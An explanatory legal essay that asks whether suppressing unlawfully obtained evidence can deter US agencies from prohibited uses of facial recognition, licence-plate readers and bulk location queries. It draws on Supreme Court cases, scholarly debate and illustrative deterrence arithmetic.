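# Can excluding evidence deter prohibited uses of AI by government agencies?

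## How exclusion works and what it must do to enforce limits on AI

The exclusionary rule bars American prosecutors from proving guilt at a criminal trial with evidence that the government obtained unlawfully. Judges created it, mainly to enforce the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Legislators have since borrowed the idea for some laws and bills that limit government agencies' use of AI, most of them about facial recognition. These keep evidence out of court if an agency obtained it by violating the limit.

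Courts justify the exclusionary rule mostly as a deterrent, since officers who expect courts to exclude the evidence have less reason to search unlawfully. If that is right, the same threat should make a police department hesitate before it runs a face search that the law forbids. Lawyers disputed the deterrence claim long before anyone applied it to software, and AI adds difficulties of its own, mainly that a defendant may never find out that police used it.

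### The motion to suppress

The encyclopedia article *Exclusionary Rule*, from around 2000, uses a traffic stop as an example. Police stop a driver for speeding and find cocaine in the glove compartment while writing the ticket. The driver never consented to a search, and the officers lacked probable cause, or solid grounds to expect drugs there. Before trial, the driver's lawyer files a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to bar the prosecution from using the cocaine. The judge decides without a jury. The two sides usually disagree about what happened, so they call witnesses. If the driver testifies at this hearing, the prosecution may not use the testimony against him at trial. The article puts the burden of proof on the defence. This is a slight simplification, because courts generally require the prosecution to justify a search made without a warrant.

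If the judge sides with the driver, the prosecution can appeal before any verdict. If the order stands, the prosecution has to drop the charge, because it has no case without the cocaine. Often the prosecution loses less. If the officers had also found a packet in the trunk, and had found one of the two lawfully, the driver could still go to prison for that one. Even when the evidence is excluded, he does not get the drugs back, and the police keep whatever they learned from the search.

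Police normally use a face search match as an investigative lead, and nobody offers it to the jury as proof. An order that suppressed only the match would therefore not weaken the prosecution's case. Suppression weakens the case only if it also covers derived evidence, meaning evidence that police found only because of the earlier unlawful step, such as a gun in the apartment of the man whose name the software produced. Lawyers call this the fruit of the poisonous tree. The exclusionary rule covers it in principle, though courts admit it when its link to the unlawful step is remote enough.

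### From judicial integrity to deterrence

In 1886 the Supreme Court suggested in passing that courts should refuse evidence from unlawful searches, but it did not follow that suggestion for nearly thirty years. As *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (Oaks, 1970) recounts, *Weeks v. United States* (1914) then made exclusion the law in federal courts. The Court justified the rule in moral terms, saying that to approve such a search would be to affirm "a manifest neglect if not an open defiance" of the Constitution. Justice Holmes made a similar argument in a 1928 dissent, writing that he would rather some criminals escape than have the government play an ignoble part. On this view, courts exclude evidence to keep themselves out of the wrongdoing, whether or not exclusion changes how police behave.

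In *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's protection binds state officers as well as federal ones, but it left states free to admit evidence obtained in violation of it, and many did. This mattered because state and local police do most of the policing in the United States.

The case that ended this arrangement began in May 1957, when Cleveland police came to Dollree Mapp's home looking for a bombing suspect and betting equipment. She refused to let them in, but they forced their way inside without a search warrant and found obscene material in a basement trunk. Ohio convicted her of possessing it (Teaching American History, *Mapp v. Ohio*). In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required every state to exclude evidence from unlawful searches. The majority gave both reasons for exclusion. It repeated an earlier statement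 that the rule works by "removing the incentive to disregard" the constitutional guarantee (National Constitution Center, *Mapp v. Ohio (1961)*). It also invoked "the imperative of judicial integrity" (Street Law, *Mapp v. Ohio / Excerpts from the Majority Opinion*, 2020) and added that if the criminal goes free, "it is the law that sets him free."

These reasons lead to different rules. A judge who excludes evidence to protect the court's integrity has no obvious reason to admit it in some proceedings and not others, because it is equally tainted in all of them, but one who excludes it to deter misconduct can ask each time whether the deterrence justifies losing the evidence. The Court took the second approach in 1965, when it declined to apply *Mapp* to older convictions because freeing those prisoners could not deter searches that police had already made. Oaks doubted that concern for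 integrity had ever decided a case. He pointed out that American courts would try a defendant whom police had kidnapped or arrested unlawfully, and that nobody thought less of English or Canadian courts for having no exclusionary rule.

In *United States v. Calandra* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the main purpose of excluding unlawfully obtained evidence is to deter future police misconduct. Federal agents with a warrant for gambling records had searched John Calandra's machine-tool business in Cleveland and taken a card that seemed to record payments to a loan shark. A grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring federal charges, wanted to question him about it. The lower courts found the search unlawful and let him refuse to answer, but the Supreme Court reversed them. The majority called the exclusionary rule "a judicially created remedy" and said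 no defendant had a personal constitutional right to it. Applying it to grand juries, they reasoned, would obstruct their work and add very little deterrence. The same reasoning explained why only the victim of a search may object to the evidence, and only when the government tries to convict him with it.

The majority conceded in a footnote that people disagreed about whether the rule worked, but said it did not need to settle the matter. Four years earlier, Oaks had looked for convincing evidence of deterrence and found none. The Court had therefore rested the rule on a factual premise that nobody had verified, which gave it a reason to trim the rule wherever the premise looked weak. A legislature that copies the Court's version of the rule into an AI statute also adopts the Court's limits, but it does not have to copy that version. It can bar the evidence from grand juries and deportation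 hearings too, or justify exclusion on grounds other than deterrence.

### Exclusion because the evidence is unreliable

Courts exclude much evidence for reasons unrelated to police misconduct. The rule against hearsay, for example, generally bars a witness from repeating what someone else said, because the jury cannot judge how far to trust a person who is not there. But cocaine found in an illegal search proves possession just as well as cocaine found in a legal one, which is why excluding it makes people angry.

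Facial recognition blurs the line between unreliable evidence and forbidden uses, since a match may be wrong and the search that produced it may also be forbidden. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is the clearest attempt to deal with unreliable evidence. Federal courts already require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to those courts' rules of evidence, worried about AI output presented without an expert, for example by a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract that Solum (2026) reprints in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Bellin would treat such statements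 as hearsay. The committee's draft would instead require whoever offers the output to prove that it comes from reliable methods, reliably applied to enough data. That would ordinarily take an expert, and the other side would get notice before trial.

Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a first version, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). A year later, after mixed public comments, it rewrote the text but decided to consult technology experts in the autumn rather than seek another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking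 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Even if it were in force, Rule 707 would do little to enforce a limit on AI, because it tests whether output is reliable, not whether it was lawfully obtained. A judge applying it would admit a face match from a banned search if the prosecution could prove the match was accurate. The rule also covers only output presented at trial, so a police department could comply by using face matches only as leads.

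### Which uses, and what makes them prohibited

Most of the dispute concerns three technologies. Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most likely matches. Licence-plate readers are cameras that photograph passing cars, read the plates automatically and store each one with its time and place. A bulk location query gives police records of which phones were near a certain place at a certain time. Some of these queries are only database lookups, and whether to call them AI is partly a matter of taste. They belong with the others because all three let an agency search through many people it does not suspect, at almost no cost, in the hope of finding a suspect.

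A prohibited use here is one in which an agency breaches a statute, a constitutional rule, a court order or a binding policy. The constitutional limits expanded in 2026. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Midlothian, Virginia, had used a geofence warrant, which covers the phones inside a drawn boundary, to get location records from Google. The records led them to Okello Chatrie, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that acquiring the records was a Fourth Amendment search. Chatrie could object even though Google held the data, because the privacy interest was his.

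A defendant can win a ruling like this one and still be far from getting the evidence suppressed. The police did have a warrant, and, as Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* (2026) stresses, the majority left the lower courts to decide whether it rested on probable cause and was specific enough. The case also did not settle anything about face searches, where the limits come largely from statutes and department policies. Judges seldom exclude evidence because an officer broke a department's own manual, and they often admit it after a breach of statute unless the legislature has said otherwise.

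### The chain that has to hold

For the threat of exclusion to discourage a prohibited use, five things have to be true of it:

1. The use leads to a contested criminal case. Many uses end without a charge, and most people whom American prosecutors do charge plead guilty, which usually ends any challenge to the evidence.
2. The defendant learns of the use. No lawyer can move to suppress the results of a search that she has never heard of.
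3. The court finds a breach, and the breach is of a kind that carries exclusion.
4. No exception lets the evidence in. The best known is the good-faith exception, which covers officials who reasonably relied on, say, a warrant that later proved defective.
5. The loss reaches the people who decide whether to use the tool.

The table applies the first four conditions in turn to 1,000 prohibited uses. Each percentage is a share of the uses that got past the row above, so the percentages multiply. They are invented for illustration.

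| Condition | Illustrative share | Uses left | Uses left if every defendant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to a contested criminal case | 30% | 300 | 300 |
| Defendant learns of the use | 20% | 60 | 300 |
| Court finds a breach that carries exclusion | 50% | 30 | 150 |
| No exception applies | 50% | 15 | 75 |

With these numbers the agency loses its evidence in 15 cases out of 1,000, or 1.5%. None of the figures is outlandish, and a 50% chance of winning at each legal stage is generous to the defence. Full disclosure alone would raise the total to 7.5%, while abolishing every exception would only double it to 3%. Different figures could change that ordering, but the condition with the lowest share always has the most room to improve, and disclosure may well be the lowest where AI supplies only a lead. Because of the 30% in the top row, exclusion would still not affect 700 of the 1,000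 uses even if every defendant knew, every judge agreed and no exceptions existed.

Whether a 1.5% or 7.5% chance of losing evidence deters an agency depends on what it would otherwise have done. If the agency could have got the same evidence lawfully, for example by applying for a warrant, it gains from breaking the rule whenever the trouble of complying outweighs *p* × *G*, where *G* is the value of the evidence and *p* is the chance of losing it. At 1.5%, even a little trouble might be enough. Exclusion deters less under an outright ban, because the agency has no lawful route to the evidence. A breach then brings it (1 − *p*) × *G* on average, and obedience brings it nothing. If the evidence is suppressed, the agency is no worse off than if it had obeyed, apart from some wasted work. Even a 50% chance of suppression would leave the breach worth trying if the search takes little effort,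 and face searches take very little. *Exclusionary Rule* makes a similar point about ordinary police work. Officers sometimes have reason to search unlawfully even when they are certain to lose the evidence, because they still take the drugs off the street and learn something.

So exclusion has to hurt in some way beyond the lost evidence. The fifth condition is that losing must matter to someone who could change the practice. It has no row in the table because it does not affect how often the agency loses. The analyst who runs a face search may work in a different agency from the detective who asked for it, and the prosecutor who loses the motion a year later works for neither of them. Unless someone reports the loss back and a supervisor acts on it, the analyst will run the next search the same way.

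## The case that losing evidence deters agencies

Those who defend exclusion as a deterrent point out that the usual motive for an unlawful search is to get evidence. In *Elkins v. United States* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the exclusionary rule aims "to prevent, not to repair," by "removing the incentive", a phrase the majority in *Mapp* repeated.

State officers in Oregon unlawfully seized recordings from a home, and federal prosecutors, whose agents had taken no part, used them to convict two men of intercepting telephone calls. Federal courts allowed this at the time under the silver platter doctrine. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine, partly because it tempted federal officers to encourage unlawful searches by state officers. The same temptation arises with AI. A city police department that may not run face searches gives up little if it can ask the county sheriff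 to run them and use the results in court. To remove the incentive, a legislature has to bar the evidence whichever agency ran the search.

### Spoiling the evidence

In *Perspectives on the Fourth Amendment*, Amsterdam (1974) compared excluding evidence to a practice of some appliance shops in the 1970s, which branded each buyer's Social Security number into the chassis of a new television so that a thief could not sell it for much. He acknowledged that thieves would still take some branded sets, but he likened a court that admits unlawful evidence to a government buyer "paying premium prices" for goods it knows to be marked. Rosenthal quotes the passage at length forty years later in *Seven Theses in Grudging Defense of the Exclusionary Rule*. The claim is modest, since exclusion, like the brand, reduces the gain from breaking the law but adds no penalty.

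The brand protects the television's owner, though, while exclusion seems to protect a criminal. John Henry Wigmore, the leading American writer on evidence in the early twentieth century, mocked the rule with a story about two Romans. Titus runs an illegal lottery, Flavius violates the constitution to catch him, and the court teaches Flavius a lesson by releasing Titus. The majority in *Elkins* quoted the story and answered it with Justice Jackson's 1949 dissent. Jackson wrote that officers search many innocent people and find nothing. Courts never hear of those searches, and the victims have no evidence to suppress. Judges can protect them only indirectly, by excluding evidence from similar searches in the cases that do reach court, which makes such searches less rewarding.

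Jackson's answer suits AI fairly well. Nearly all the people in a face search database have nothing to do with the crime and will never know that the software examined their faces. Only the defendant can file a motion to suppress. His motion helps the others only if the searches that affect them are part of the same practice as the ones that end in prosecutions.

### Pressure on the whole agency

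Rosenthal, a law professor at Chapman University, acknowledges that an officer who loses a suppression hearing pays no fine and usually keeps his job. He argues that the pressure falls on mayors and police chiefs. Voters dislike seeing guilty people walk free because the police blundered, so mayors and chiefs dislike it too, and chiefs can train and discipline their officers. This is systemic deterrence, which works through an agency's rules, training and supervision and does not depend on each officer's fear of losing a case.

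Exclusion alone never gives an agency enough reason to obey an outright ban, because an agency that breaks the ban can still expect to keep evidence worth (1 − *p*) × *G*. Political harm can supply the missing incentive. If losing evidence publicly also does the agency harm equal to *C*, breaking the ban is no longer worthwhile once *C* exceeds *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*. If courts suppress the evidence half the time, the harm need only match the value of the evidence. At a suppression rate of 7.5%, it must be about 12 times as large, and at 1.5% about 66 times. An ordinary drug case is unlikely to embarrass a department that much. A murder case might, which is why Rosenthal thinks most of the deterrent force lies in the threat to the gravest prosecutions. On his account, a legislature that exempts serious crimes from exclusion would remove most of the deterrent.

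The best evidence for the systemic view is what police officials said after *Mapp* imposed exclusion. Kamisar collected their reactions in *In Defense of the Search and Seizure Exclusionary Rule*. Michael Murphy, then New York's police commissioner, recalled "tidal waves and earthquakes" and retraining for everyone from the top administrators to each foot patrolman. His deputy, Leonard Reisman, told officers they were learning search law so late in their careers because courts had admitted illegally seized evidence anyway, "so the feeling was, why bother?" A New York prosecutor typed up a crude summary of federal search law for a convention of district attorneys and found it in great demand. In Philadelphia, Arlen Specter, then a young prosecutor and later a senator, complained that the police could no longer search a man idling on a corner without cause, a search the Constitution had already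 forbidden. Kamisar argues that all these officials treated the Fourth Amendment as new law, although only the penalty was new.

It is a good point, but officials facing an unwelcome ruling have some reason to exaggerate the upheaval, and a training course does not prove that officers changed what they did on the street. Researchers who tried to measure that change got conflicting results. Rosenthal acknowledges this and makes the more cautious claim that scholars dispute the size of the effect, though hardly anyone doubts that it exists. Even Oaks, who found no convincing proof of deterrence, thought the rule had made police more aware of constitutional requirements.

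California's constitution limited searches more strictly than the federal one in some respects. At one point the state stopped excluding evidence for breaches of those extra limits, though the limits remained law. Police trainers then taught officers to ignore them, according to the law professor David Sklansky, whose account Rosenthal reports. If that is typical, a department will read an AI statute only for the rules whose breach could lose it a case.

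Two dissenting justices applied the systemic argument to cases where no officer at the scene had done much wrong. In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the majority admitted evidence that police had found under a defective warrant, reasoning that the mistake was the magistrate's. Justice Brennan dissented. Bandes (2009), in *The Roberts Court and the Future of the Exclusionary Rule*, summarises the dissenters' reply that the Fourth Amendment binds the government as a whole, and that losing the evidence would give both police and magistrates a reason to take more care.

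In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, was looking for a reason to arrest Bennie Dean Herring and asked a neighbouring county whether it had a warrant for him. The county's computer showed one, but the county had withdrawn it five months earlier and nobody had updated the record. Officers arrested Herring, searched him and found contraband and a weapon. The Supreme Court majority let the prosecution use both because the error was merely careless. Justice Ginsburg objected that negligence law rests on the idea that liability makes people more careful. Bandes, a law professor at DePaul University, concludes that an agency which loses cases over bad records has a reason to keep its records accurate. Many AI errors will probably resemble this one. A stale entry on a list of wanted number plates or an old photograph under the wrong name can send police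 to the wrong person without anyone meaning to break a rule.

Rosenthal defends exclusion but thinks Ginsburg's comparison fails. He argues that liability for negligence deters by making people pay damages, while exclusion deters through politics, so chiefs will keep training their officers as long as enough prosecutions remain at risk, even if courts forgive some mistakes. If Ginsburg is right, agencies can learn from each exception in an AI law which kind of carelessness won't lose them evidence. The law could include several exceptions and still deter if Rosenthal is right, provided courts can still exclude evidence in the cases that make the news.

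### A remedy that needs no new agency

Exclusion also gives defendants facing prison a strong reason to look for breaches. Their lawyers and the judge are already working on the case, so nobody has to create an inspectorate or fund one every year. Kamisar quotes the law professor William Stuntz, who observed that exclusion claims "are inexpensive to raise" and usually require little investigation by the defence. Judges also control the remedy themselves, whereas fines and dismissals depend on police chiefs and prosecutors who may not want to impose them.

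Kamisar gives an example of what happens when courts admit unlawfully obtained evidence. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to apply the exclusionary rule to deportation hearings, partly because the immigration service had its own procedures for preventing and punishing unlawful searches. Justice White, dissenting, noted that the majority could not cite one occasion when anyone had used them. The service had dismissed eleven officers and suspended nine in recent years, but it did not claim that any of them had been punished for an unlawful search. An AI policy that promises audits and discipline deserves the same check of whether anyone has used them.

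Critics reply that although exclusion costs the treasury little, it loses convictions. Bandes answers that the Fourth Amendment itself causes that loss, because police who had obeyed it would never have had the evidence. Her answer is strongest where the law bans a tool outright, because a legislature that forbids face searches, for example, has already accepted that some crimes will go unsolved. It is weaker where police could have found the same evidence lawfully, because exclusion then loses convictions that obeying the law would not have lost. Courts address much of that problem through the independent source and inevitable discovery doctrines, under which they admit evidence that police also found lawfully or would have found lawfully anyway.

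Stuntz's remark that the defence need not investigate much is harder to apply to AI, because the defendant did not see the search.

### Kerr's case for exclusion in surveillance statutes

The arguments so far assume that people know what the rule forbids. Kerr (2003), in *Lifting the "Fog" of Internet Surveillance*, argued that exclusion also makes the law clear. He knew the government's side because he had been a trial attorney in the Justice Department's computer crime section, according to Lawfare's *Orin Kerr*. After testifying to Congress about the Patriot Act, he restated the argument in a blog post, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Patriot Act and the Exclusionary Rule* (2005).

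Congress passed its first internet privacy law in 1986. Kerr says the Justice Department agreed to accept it on the condition that it contain no suppression remedy. People whose email the government read unlawfully could sue for damages, but they could not use the statute to keep the messages out of court. The Fourth Amendment might have kept them out in theory, though Kerr thought it played almost no role in practice.

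Kerr argued that when a defendant can move to suppress, prosecutors must explain and justify each step of the investigation on the public record. Under this bargain, the government's methods stayed mostly secret. Few people sued, partly because they did not know enough about what the government had done to challenge it. The bargain also hurt prosecutors, who never got the chance to show judges how the statutes worked. Most rulings came from civil suits between private parties, in which judges had no earlier cases to guide them and kept misreading the law. Kerr proposed that Congress add a suppression remedy to the surveillance statutes.

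AI statutes resemble the internet laws Kerr described. A law may allow a face search only in an emergency, or forbid an arrest based on a match alone, but until a court rules, nobody can be sure what counts as an emergency or how much further evidence is enough. If the only remedy is a lawsuit that few people know enough to bring, those terms could stay vague for decades. Agencies would then interpret them in their own favour, and a cautious department would have no way to learn that it was being too cautious. If courts could suppress the evidence, prosecutors and defence lawyers would argue over the terms in ordinary criminal cases, and appeal courts would settle them.

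Chatrie's case shows that the method works, but slowly. His challenge to the evidence against him led to the Supreme Court's ruling on location records seven years after the robbery.

The method also depends on defendants having something to win. Officers who act under an unsettled rule can often say that they relied on it reasonably. If that always keeps the evidence admissible, defendants have no reason to contest a doubtful reading. Courts now admit evidence from searches that followed precedent later overturned, and Rosenthal warns that search law would stop developing if they did the same whenever the law was unsettled. Damages suits would not make up for this, since officials are immune unless they broke clearly established law. A legislature that wants the benefit Kerr describes from an AI statute should therefore let the first defendants who succeed have the evidence suppressed, even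 when officials made an honest mistake.

### What logs and central control add

Suppression hearings about street searches often come down to an officer's word against a defendant's, and Kamisar concedes that officers frequently lie at them. Lawyers and judges interviewed in Chicago said the same. A face search system, by contrast, can record who ran each search, when, with which picture and for what stated reason, and a judge can compare that record with the testimony. The majority in *Herring* also left room to exclude evidence when carelessness is recurring or systemic. A defendant can seldom prove that about frisks but might prove it from a year of search records. These benefits disappear if the agency is allowed to delete the records or keep them from the defence.

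The threat of exclusion should spread faster in a centrally controlled agency. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and following it for 28 days was a search (ABA Journal, *Jones Decision Spurs FBI to Disable 3,000 GPS Devices*). The FBI told its agents to stop using such devices immediately. Its general counsel, Andrew Weissmann, said the bureau risked having cases overturned without new guidance (ABC News, *Supreme Court Ruling Prompts FBI to Turn Off 3,000 Tracking Devices*, 2012). Government lawyers had spent weeks before the ruling persuading judges to issue warrants for trackers already in the field. Michigan Public (2012) reported that agents still had to switch off 250 devices that they could not turn back on, about one in twelve of those in use. That suggests the bureau could find lawful grounds for most of the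 rest, and that the rule mainly added paperwork.

The FBI would presumably have obeyed the Supreme Court even without a threat to its cases, so the episode doesn't show how much exclusion mattered. But it shows how quickly an agency can change a practice that one office controls. Disabling a face search system is even easier, since an administrator can close every account in an afternoon and nobody has to retrieve devices from cars.

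Central control also links an agency's cases, so one ruling can affect many of them. If an agency runs 100 banned searches, each with a 1.5% chance of suppression, and courts judge each search alone, it keeps the evidence from 98 or 99 of them on average. If one successful challenge exposed the practice and led courts to suppress the evidence from all 100, the agency would have only a 22% chance of keeping any evidence, and the average number of searches whose evidence it kept would fall to 22. Real losses would be smaller, because many defendants would already have pleaded guilty and courts would excuse some of the searches. Still, an agency that relies on one tool could lose more from a single adverse ruling than one whose officers each break the rules in their own way.

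When a few vendors serve many agencies, a ruling against one department's use of a product shows every other customer that its own evidence could be excluded too. The vendor can change the product for all of them at once, for example by requiring a warrant number before each search. It has little reason to add that requirement on its own, since its customers are paying for matches, but it would have a reason if prosecutors had lost cases over the product.

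## The case that exclusion misses its target

Critics of the exclusionary rule say that suppressing evidence hurts almost nobody who could have prevented the search. Chief Justice Warren Burger argued this in his dissent in *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents of Federal Bureau of Narcotics* (1971). In 1965 federal agents had searched Webster Bivens's apartment and arrested him without a warrant, but he was never tried. He therefore had no evidence to suppress, and the majority let him sue the agents for damages instead. Burger thought that only Congress could create such a remedy, but he agreed that the case showed a gap in the rule the Court had relied on for more than 55 years. He called the hope that the rule would control officials "hardly more than a wistful dream."

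### Who bears the loss, and when

Burger wrote that exclusion does not penalize the officer who made the search, and that his department rarely disciplines him. The prosecutor loses the case, but he seldom takes part in searches and has no authority over the police. Oaks, whose study Burger cited, quoted a presidential commission as saying that Americans had not generally made prosecutors responsible for supervising the police. Oaks also argued that officers care most about what their own department expects. In some high-crime districts, supervisors encouraged officers to search cars without legal grounds, so an officer who lost a case over such a search had done nothing his colleagues disapproved of.

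The loss also comes late. Burger pointed out that several years often pass before the last court rules, and the officer may never hear the result. This is a little unfair, since trial judges usually decide motions to suppress within months, but only an appeal settles the law for other officers, and appeals are slow. Geller, in *Enforcing the Fourth Amendment* (1975), grouped these complaints under headings such as "No Personal Bite," "Delayed Bite" and "Misdirected Bite." In *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule* (1999), the law professor Christopher Slobogin turned them into a psychological argument that people learn from consequences that reach them personally and soon, so exclusion is badly designed to teach individual officers anything.

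AI makes both problems worse. An analyst who runs 20 face searches a day will run about 15,000 in the three years it might take to decide an appeal. If a state bureau runs 1,000 prohibited searches for 200 police departments and courts suppress the results in 15 cases, those losses could fall on 15 different prosecutors, none of whom would see the pattern.

### Searches that were never meant for trial

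Exclusion gives police no reason to avoid a search if they don't want evidence for court. Oaks thought most police work was of this kind. Officers frisk people to get guns off the street, or make arrests to show the public that they are doing something. Baltimore police arrested 3,719 people for "investigation" in 1964 and released 98% of them without charge. Some police forces raided gamblers illegally, kept the money and equipment, and let the gamblers go, knowing that no prosecution could succeed.

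Oaks expected the rule to work much better against coerced confessions, because police question suspects mostly to get statements they can use in court. The same distinction applies to AI tools. A laboratory that uses software to interpret a mixed DNA sample usually wants a result that a prosecutor can show to a jury, so excluding the result would defeat most of the laboratory's purpose. A detective who runs a face search wants a name, and if he only wanted to learn who attended a demonstration, he has what he wanted even if a court would exclude the result.

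Exclusion helps innocent people least. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, notes that before *Bivens* a person whom federal officers searched unlawfully and never charged could in theory sue for trespass, but only under state law. Exclusion offered him nothing. Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, has attacked the rule on this ground for decades. Amar (1994), in *Fourth Amendment First Principles*, called it "initially plausible but ultimately misguided," and by 2016, in *The Court after Scalia*, he was calling it despicable and dispensable. He objects that the rule helps people roughly in proportion to their guilt. If police search two houses without a warrant and find a body in only one, the rule greatly helps the person hiding the body but does nothing for the neighbour.

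Face searches make this imbalance worse. Suppose each search returns 20 candidates, at most one of whom is the man in the picture. A thousand searches would then return at least 19,000 wrong candidates, and a detective might look up their records, visit their employers or arrest one of them. If the detective arrests the wrong man, he will probably find no stolen goods at the man's home, and the prosecutor will drop the case. So the mistakes that do innocent people the most harm tend to leave no evidence to suppress, while an accurate match from a forbidden search may give a guilty defendant good grounds to have evidence suppressed. Justice Jackson's answer, that excluding evidence against the guilty discourages forbidden searches of everyone, still holds in principle, but it depends entirely on how strongly exclusion discourages the agency.

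Amar also argues that the Fourth Amendment does not mention excluding evidence, and that early Americans enforced it by suing the officials who trespassed. Even if he is right, a legislature could still write exclusion into an AI statute, because the remedy would then not need a basis in the Constitution.

### The break-even objection

An agency often keeps its gain from an unlawful search whatever a court later does. The search may have saved a detective some paperwork or led him to a stolen car. To deter such a search, the loss from suppression must exceed 1/*p* times the gain, where *p* is the chance of suppression. That is about 67 times the gain at a 1.5% chance and about 13 times at 7.5%, slightly more than the 66 and 12 times needed if suppression wiped out the gain. Exclusion alone falls far short of this because it takes away no more than the search produced.

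Defenders of exclusion reply that an unlawful search can also ruin a case that lawful work would have won. Suppose a detective skips applying for a court order before running a face search because the application would take her two hours. The judge later suppresses the match and everything police found in the suspect's apartment, and the prosecution collapses. If the chance of suppression is 1.5%, she does better to apply for the order when the conviction is worth more than about 133 hours of work to her. If the chance is 7.5%, the threshold falls to about 27 hours.

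Most detectives would value a murder conviction above either figure, but few would value a conviction for bicycle theft above even the lower one. The reply is therefore strong in serious cases. But AI also makes it easy to search for suspects in minor cases, where the reply mostly fails. An agency with thousands of bicycle thefts and shoplifting videos to work through has little reason to spend two hours on each.

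The reply also assumes that lawful work would have succeeded. If lawful work would have identified the thief only 90% of the time, the detective who breaks the rule still wins more often, because she keeps her evidence 92.5% of the time even at the higher suppression rate. Where the law bans face searches altogether, the alternative is ordinary detective work, which solves only a minority of thefts. An agency that breaks the ban therefore loses very few convictions that it would otherwise have had.

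A further difficulty is the inevitable discovery doctrine, which admits unlawfully obtained evidence that police would have found lawfully anyway. If courts apply it generously, an unlawful search can never lose police a case that lawful work would have won. They risk that loss only where judges distinguish what police *would* have done from what they *could* have done. Many judges do, and refuse to excuse officers who skipped a warrant merely because a judge would have granted one. A legislature that wants exclusion to protect a court-order requirement for face searches should write that refusal into the statute.

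### Too harsh and too weak

Other critics say that exclusion punishes too much. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued in *Rethinking the Fourth Amendment* (1981) that the harm from losing a conviction is unrelated to the harm the search did, and can be far greater. Burger made the same point, objecting that courts inflict "capital punishment" on all evidence, however small the police error. Freeing a mouse in a schoolroom and freeing a tiger are both illegal, he wrote, but nobody would punish them alike.

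This is compatible with the objection that exclusion barely deters, because the public bears most of the harm when a guilty person goes free and the agency bears little of it. Exclusion can therefore do society far too much harm and still not be enough to change what the agency does.

Pizzi (2011), in *The Need to Overrule Mapp v. Ohio*, draws on classical deterrence theory, which holds that consistent, proportionate penalties deter people better than rare, severe ones. He compares exclusion with the death penalty, whose deterrent effect is still disputed after decades. The comparison fits a single officer better than a large agency. An officer may never lose a case, so the threat feels remote. At a 1.5% suppression rate, an agency that runs 10,000 prohibited searches a year can expect courts to suppress the results of about 150, and it can accept that predictable loss as a routine part of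 its work.

Pizzi's theory also points to a small penalty on every prohibited search, which AI makes easier to apply. If the agency gains 1 from each such search, a penalty slightly above 1 would remove the incentive without the 67-fold loss that exclusion needs. Most illegal frisks leave no trace, so nobody could penalize every one, but an auditor could use a face search system's logs to penalize each prohibited search.

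### How juries and judges adjust

Tonja Jacobi, a law professor, argued in *The Law and Economics of the Exclusionary Rule* (2011) that exclusion changes how courts weigh the remaining evidence. In ten hypothetical drug trials, the prosecution relies on testimony and shows the jury no drugs. The police found none in eight of them, and the judge excluded the drugs in the other two. Without an exclusionary rule, jurors could infer that the police found no drugs in any of the ten. Jurors who know about the rule have to allow a one-in-five chance in each case that the police did find drugs. This hurts the innocent defendants among the eight, although they had nothing to exclude. Judges may make a similar allowance for a prosecutor whose case looks weak.

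The effect is probably small in ordinary drug cases, because prosecutors tend to drop the charge once the drugs are excluded, so no jury hears the case. It could be larger where police use AI for leads. An officer may testify only that "the investigation" led to the defendant, and jurors who have read about facial recognition could guess that software identified him, whether or not it did. The defence cannot cross-examine anyone about a match that jurors have only imagined, and jurors may trust it more than they would have trusted a real match after hearing its error rate.

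Judges can also avoid excluding evidence by deciding that the police broke no rule. When suppressing a murder weapon might free a murderer, a judge can instead read the law narrowly and call the search lawful, which weakens the right for everyone in later cases. Amar and Slobogin both think judges have narrowed the Fourth Amendment this way for decades. Slobogin adds that judges see a skewed sample, since nearly everyone who asks them to suppress evidence was caught with it.

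This objection applies to Kerr's hope that suppression hearings would clarify vague surveillance laws, because they would do so in cases where a narrow reading of the laws' limits keeps a guilty person in custody. Suppose a statute allows face searches only in an emergency, and the first defendant to test it is a kidnapper whom police identified three weeks after the crime. If the court strains to call that an emergency, the agency can add "kidnapping, any date" to the list of reasons in its search software the next morning, and every analyst will then use the wider meaning. By contrast, a street officer who hears of a lenient ruling still has to remember it and apply it.

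A legislature can limit how far judges narrow a prohibition by leaving them less to interpret. For example, a rule that nobody may run a face search without entering a valid warrant number is hard to read narrowly. Courts could also hold the search unlawful but admit the evidence under an exception, which would keep the right formally intact but remove the penalty. If agencies had to pay large damages instead, judges might narrow the law to spare them that too, so the problem is not unique to exclusion.

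### Abolition, but not yet

Oaks ended his study with what he called a polemic, admitting that his data did not fully support it. He wrote that the exclusionary rule "should be abolished, but not quite yet." He thought it gave the police a reason to lie and turned the defendant's trial into a trial of the officer. He also objected that when the defendant and the officer have both broken the law, both go free. He would have accepted that outcome from a remedy that worked.

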